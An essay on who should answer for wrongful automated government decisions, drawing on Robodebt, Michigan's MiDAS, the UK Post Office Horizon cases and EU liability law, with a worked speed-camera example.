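### Five years of legal advice

The scheme's designers needed a law allowing them to use averaged income, but none existed. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, had heard this from its own lawyers before the scheme began.

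| Date | Advice or ruling | What the departments did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law | Told ministers in February 2015 that the plan needed new legislation, then sent cabinet a proposal that said it didn't and left out averaging |
| 2017 | An in-house lawyer wrote that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", citing no statute or case | Gave this advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating, and handed over the 2014 advice only when pressed |
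| Over the life of the scheme | Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them | Corrected those debts and kept averaging everyone else's income |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice concluded that the law did not permit averaging | Left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove one woman's debt | Recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end her court case, and agreed to consult the Solicitor-General |
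| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence | Settled Amato's case and stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The tribunal rulings show that an agency can comply with every order to annul a decision and keep making the same decision in other cases. The department could have appealed and got a binding answer, but it fixed only the individual cases. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so the next person had no way to find out that others had won.

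The Ombudsman's investigation made things worse. Officials gave him an untrue account of why the 2014 advice no longer applied, and in April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately captured the legal requirements. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. An outside check that relies on the agency's own account of the law can protect the fault it was meant to find.

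In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017. The commission made 57 recommendations, including a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose article on averaging had influenced one of the rulings against it, doubts that such reform is enough. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the new arrangements protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

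### What Australia repaid

The government had claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it announced that it would refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. The refunds did not compensate people for what they had lost by having to raise the money.

A class action sought compensation for that. The government settled it for about $112 million in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. In approving the settlement, the Federal Court judge described a massive failure of public administration (Murphy, 2021, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*). But he found little to indicate that ministers and senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and cited the saying that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as an explanation.

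The royal commission then uncovered the history of the legal advice. Two people from the class action applied to reopen the settlement because their lawyers hadn't had this evidence, and the lawyers planned to claim misfeasance in public office, according to The New Daily (2025). This civil wrong is much harder to prove than carelessness because the official must have knowingly abused a public power, or been recklessly indifferent to whether the act was lawful and whom it would harm.

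In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $548.5 million, and the court approved this on 23 June 2026. The money consists of $475 million in compensation, up to $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for running the scheme. The judge set aside the 2021 settlement, allowed the misfeasance claim and cut the litigation funder's share to $35 million from the $71.25 million it sought (Beach 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That leaves an average of about $3,500 each after the deductions.

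Few people will receive the average payment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) suggested fixed payments of $750 to $1,750 for people who had paid an invalid debt and didn't want an individual assessment. Those who choose an assessment can claim up to $50,000 if the debt contributed to an injury, including psychiatric illness. Close relatives can also claim if the debt contributed to a person's death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments for individual assessments, nearly nine years after the income averaging stopped.

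News reports put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Most of that is the $1.763 billion in debts that it was never owed and had to refund or cancel. The real cost was what it spent on compensation, administration and running the scheme.

The government admitted no liability in the 2025 Robodebt settlement. But in the press release announcing it, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the previous government. Victims therefore got money and a public condemnation of the scheme, but no court decided at trial who had known what.

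### What happened to the officials

The public service's own disciplinary inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct 97 times (SBS, *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*). Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services, committed 12 of those breaches, including failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice. The royal commission had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former staff and agency heads, since officials can otherwise leave before an investigation reaches them.

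In a sealed chapter, the commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024, the anti-corruption commission declined to investigate. Its inspector found that this decision involved maladministration, according to the opinion site Independent Australia, and an investigation began in April 2025.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the social services department while officials were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. They included Campbell and Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as minister and later became prime minister.

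The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to its investigators were not admissible in a criminal trial. It concluded that without these admissions there wasn't enough evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The attorney-general told Parliament that all investigations arising from the royal commission were complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). So nobody will be prosecuted as a result of those investigations.

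According to AAP, Morrison's defence was that he had relied on wrong advice from his department. The watchdog accepted that departmental failings explained why he hadn't realised the advice was misleading. This may well be right for one minister, but it shows how neither a minister nor a department may end up answering for an error. A published, Finnish-style deployment decision would have made this harder, because a named official would have had to sign a statement that averaging had a legal basis, and the minister could have asked to see it.

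### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and used it to accuse people of fraud, not just of owing money as in Robodebt. MiDAS flagged differences between what claimants and employers had reported, in some cases after spreading a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt averaged income over fortnights. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If no answer arrived in time, the system could make a finding of fraud without any human involvement. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a bill for $5,000. It collected the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

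The agency stopped deciding cases this way in 2015 and later reviewed its past decisions. The usually quoted figure, that 93% of fraud findings were wrong, comes from a first batch of 22,427 cases. In the fuller count, the fraud finding was wrong in 85% of the 40,195 cases that the machine had decided alone and in 44% of the 22,589 cases in which a person had taken some part. That makes about 44,000 false findings in total.

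Decisions that involved a person were wrong less often, but the person may not be the reason, since staff and machine probably got different kinds of case. An official who wrongly finds fraud in 44% of cases also provides little protection.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, people whom the agency had wrongly accused sued it in Michigan's courts for taking their property without a fair hearing, which the state's constitution forbids. The agency had by then returned money to many of them and argued that the constitution didn't entitle them to damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that they could sue for damages. The state settled for $20 million that October.

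The ruling matters because a fair hearing does little good if it comes years late. A worker who loses a tax refund may fall behind on rent and be evicted, and returning the refund doesn't undo the eviction. Australia's first round of refunds also returned money without making up for the harm caused by losing it.

The other case, *Cahoo*, was in federal court, where the US Constitution generally prevents people from suing a state for damages. The plaintiffs therefore sued individual officials and the companies that had worked on the system. The officials relied on qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In January 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the claim that the officials had denied people a fair hearing, because the right to notice and a hearing was already clearly established and still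 applied when the state used a computer.

The ruling was an important answer to officials who argue that technology leaves the law uncertain. But judges at that stage assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the court decided only that the claim could proceed, not that any official had to pay. The companies had a different defence, because the federal statute the plaintiffs used covers people who act with the state's authority. A contractor can argue that it only supplied software and the state made the decisions.

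### Why it is hard to reach one person

A plaintiff who gets past immunity still has to show what each defendant did, which is hard because most serious errors in these systems have several contributors. With Robodebt, one group proposed averaging, another dropped the human checks, others wrote the letters, and lawyers left their advice unfinished. The scheme might have stopped if any one of them had acted differently, but each could truthfully say that the harm also depended on other people's decisions.

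Hirvonen (2023), in *Just accountability structures*, connects this "problem of many hands" to the difficulty of proving what caused harm in a complex system, and expects that personal liability may remain mostly symbolic as a result. The records recommended earlier would help, because they show who approved a rule, who changed a setting and when. They stop people from denying their part, even though the causes remain just as complex.

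A contract can also limit how much a supplier pays for its errors. Suppose a company earns €2 million a year for running a city's cameras, and its contract limits its liability to one year's fees. A fault in its software leads to 60,000 wrongful fines of €100, and the city spends €1 million on tracing drivers and processing their refunds. The city can give back the €6 million it collected, but late charges, legal claims and administration could easily cost more than the €2 million it can recover from the company. The drivers are not parties to the contract, so they may have no claim under it. The company can argue that it built what the city ordered.

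Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues that agencies need enforceable accountability for AI that vendors use on their behalf as well as for their own. That means an agency's contract should include not only audit rights but also a liability limit that reflects how many people a fault could affect and a requirement that the vendor report known defects. The agency should still pay the driver, because it chose the vendor and can pursue the vendor afterwards much more easily than a driver can.

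### Presuming that the computer was right

British courts started from the assumption that the Post Office's Horizon accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, worked correctly, but it sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, had to make good any shortfall it showed. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that drew on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, although it was also the alleged victim and held much of the evidence.

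English law once required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its output. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. This presumption is convenient when nobody seriously disputes the record. But a subpostmaster who suspected a bug needed error logs held by the Post Office and Fujitsu to raise a doubt.

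The presumption also rests on a mistake about probability. In a network of 10,000 branches, a system that gets 99.9% of monthly accounts right gets 10 wrong. If those 10 branches show a false shortfall and money is really missing from 20 others, a third of the 30 branches with a shortfall have done nothing wrong. A court that hears only the 99.9% figure will overrate the evidence, because the share of correct accusations also depends on the base rate, which here is the proportion of branches where money is really missing. The same is true of speed cameras.

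A High Court judgment in 2019 found that bugs could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but individual appeals were slow, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds more at once. This was an extraordinary step for a legislature, and it suggests that case-by-case appeals deal poorly with an error that a machine has repeated.

The presumption has been slower to change. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on how to reform it, and asked whether to distinguish evidence that software generates from material that a device records. A speed camera does both, since it takes a photograph and calculates a speed. A sensible rule would make whoever relies on the calculation disclose the system's known faults, recent changes and latest audit results. An agency that follows the procedures for logging and auditing would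 already have this information.

### What the EU's new liability law leaves out

The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. The new version applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. It covers software that follows written rules as well as AI, so in this respect it is broader than the AI Act. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

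The directive would still not help most people who get a wrongful fine, because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even in part. A €100 fine is what lawyers call pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money without injury or damage to property, and it doesn't trigger liability under the directive. Neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy alone.

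Someone who became clinically depressed because of a false fraud finding might have a claim, but would have to show that the software was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the illness. Robodebt would be a difficult case because the software did what the department designed it to do, and the design broke the law.

A second proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue when someone's fault caused harm through an AI system. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a link between the fault and the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. People who have lost only money therefore depend on national compensation law, and usually on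 whether they can sue the agency.

### The nearest human

When a system fails, the blame can fall on whoever was closest to it, even if that person had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009, after which more attention fell on the operators and pilots than on the systems that had confused them.

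A reviewer of automated fines can easily be blamed for other people's errors, because the reviewer's name is on the decision but somebody else chose the caseload, the screen and the evidence. New York's reviewers, for instance, could not have seen from a photograph that a bus route was still in its warning phase. Disciplining them for missing this would punish people who lacked the information, and the screen would still not show it. A reviewer who had the information and ignored it is more to blame, and the tests for rubber-stamping can help to identify such cases.

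In the Horizon cases, the accused was the person nearest the computer. When it produced a shortfall, the obvious explanation seemed to be that the subpostmaster at the terminal had taken the money. Robodebt similarly put the burden on the person who got the letter, who had to find five-year-old payslips to disprove the department's sum. Elish's idea is usually applied to operators, but in enforcement the person penalised may take more of the blame than any employee.

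### Learning from errors or punishing them

Hirvonen, a legal scholar in Helsinki, asks whether accountability should depend so much on sanctions. Research on aviation, railways and hospitals suggests that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. In one study, railway staff were reluctant to report problems to their superiors because of a culture of blame. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that prosecuting the front-line operator removes only one part of a failure. An official who risks a criminal charge by reporting a coding error may stay silent, and the error may then go on producing wrongful fines.

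Aviation has tried to solve this with a "just culture". EU rules from 2014 protect staff who report safety problems, but not those who commit wilful misconduct or seriously disregard an obvious risk. Hirvonen thinks a similar approach could work for automated decisions if criminal liability were limited to serious misconduct. She would keep personal responsibility, because officials exercise public power over citizens and the rule of law requires them to answer for it. She also thinks the power to take a dangerous system out of use may improve safety more than a fine.

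This is persuasive for honest mistakes, but it fits Robodebt badly. The officials there had written legal advice, and two of them misled the people who might have acted on it. Making staff less afraid to report errors doesn't help when senior staff have already heard about the error and prefer to continue.

Victims also have an interest in seeing the people responsible face consequences, which learning from the error doesn't satisfy. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had $11,500 taken from her bank account overnight in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The Point (2026) reports that the Greens, an Australian political party, complained that the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free".

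Holding officials personally responsible could also deter unlawful schemes. Taxpayers, not the officials, will pay the $548.5 million. An ambitious manager who expects credit for savings this year, and expects the public to pay any damages ten years later, has little financial reason to ask whether a scheme is lawful. The threat of losing a job or a pension could change that, but how much is uncertain, since officials may also respond by putting less in writing.

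Establishing the truth and securing a conviction can conflict. The anti-corruption watchdog got admissions that it could publish but prosecutors could not use. If prosecutors could have used them, the officials might not have made them, and the public would know less. An inquiry has to decide early which aim comes first.

An agency can still reduce the conflict by deciding in advance what it will punish. Staff who promptly report an error, whether their own or somebody else's, should not be disciplined for it. Concealing an error, misleading an auditor or carrying on after a written warning should be a disciplinary offence at any rank, and a crime in the worst cases. Many people who made harmful mistakes would go unpunished, which some victims will find unfair. But this policy directs punishment at conduct people can choose to avoid, and it gives whoever finds a fault a reason to put the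 warning in writing.

### One wrongful fine with four causes

Suppose a driver doing 49 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50 is fined €100, pays it and loses a day's wages disputing it. Whatever caused the error, the agency should cancel the fine, return the €100 and do the same for everyone else the fault affected. National law determines whether she can recover the lost wages, and she would usually have to sue the agency to get them. Who else should answer for the error depends on what caused it.

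Suppose first that the code was wrong. One week earlier, the limit had gone up from 40 to 50, but the program still applied the old one. The agency's records should show whom it had assigned to track changes in the law. If that person missed the change, it was probably an honest error that calls for a better procedure. If the agency had sent the new limit to its vendor and the vendor didn't install it, the agency can claim its costs under the contract. If the agency had assigned nobody, the responsible official has to explain why the system was running.

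When the fault lies in the threshold, the code is correct and the radar is accurate to within 3 kilometres an hour, as its maker promised. It measured her at 52. The tuner had lowered the threshold from 54 to 52, so drivers who were obeying the limit could be fined. If a contractor made the change without permission, it broke its contract, and the official who gave it access to the settings is partly responsible too. If the official approved the change after seeing an estimate of how many innocent drivers it would catch, the official is to blame, not the technician who typed in the number. The official may have broken no law, in which case the remedy is political, and a council or parliament can demand the reasons for the decision and reverse it.

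If a sensor is faulty, the manufacturer is the first party to consider. Suppose the radar had drifted and measured the driver's speed as 58. The agency may have a warranty claim, but the driver can't use the EU's product liability rules to recover her fine or her wages, because she has lost only money. If the agency skipped a calibration due in March, the person who should have arranged it and the official who didn't check must both answer for the error. An employee who approved the fine after comparing the photograph with the radar's own reading couldn't have detected the drift, and blaming that employee would create a moral crumple zone.

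Suppose the same radar had drifted in January, and an auditor had reported it to the responsible official in writing that month. The driver was fined in May. At 1,000 wrongful fines a month, the agency had by then taken €400,000 from innocent people after learning of the fault. The manufacturer may still owe money for the defect, but it didn't cause the delay. Personal discipline is easiest to justify when this is the cause, because a dated document shows that the official was told, and the official could have switched the camera off. If the official also told a court or an ombudsman that the camera was working, prosecutors should look at the case.
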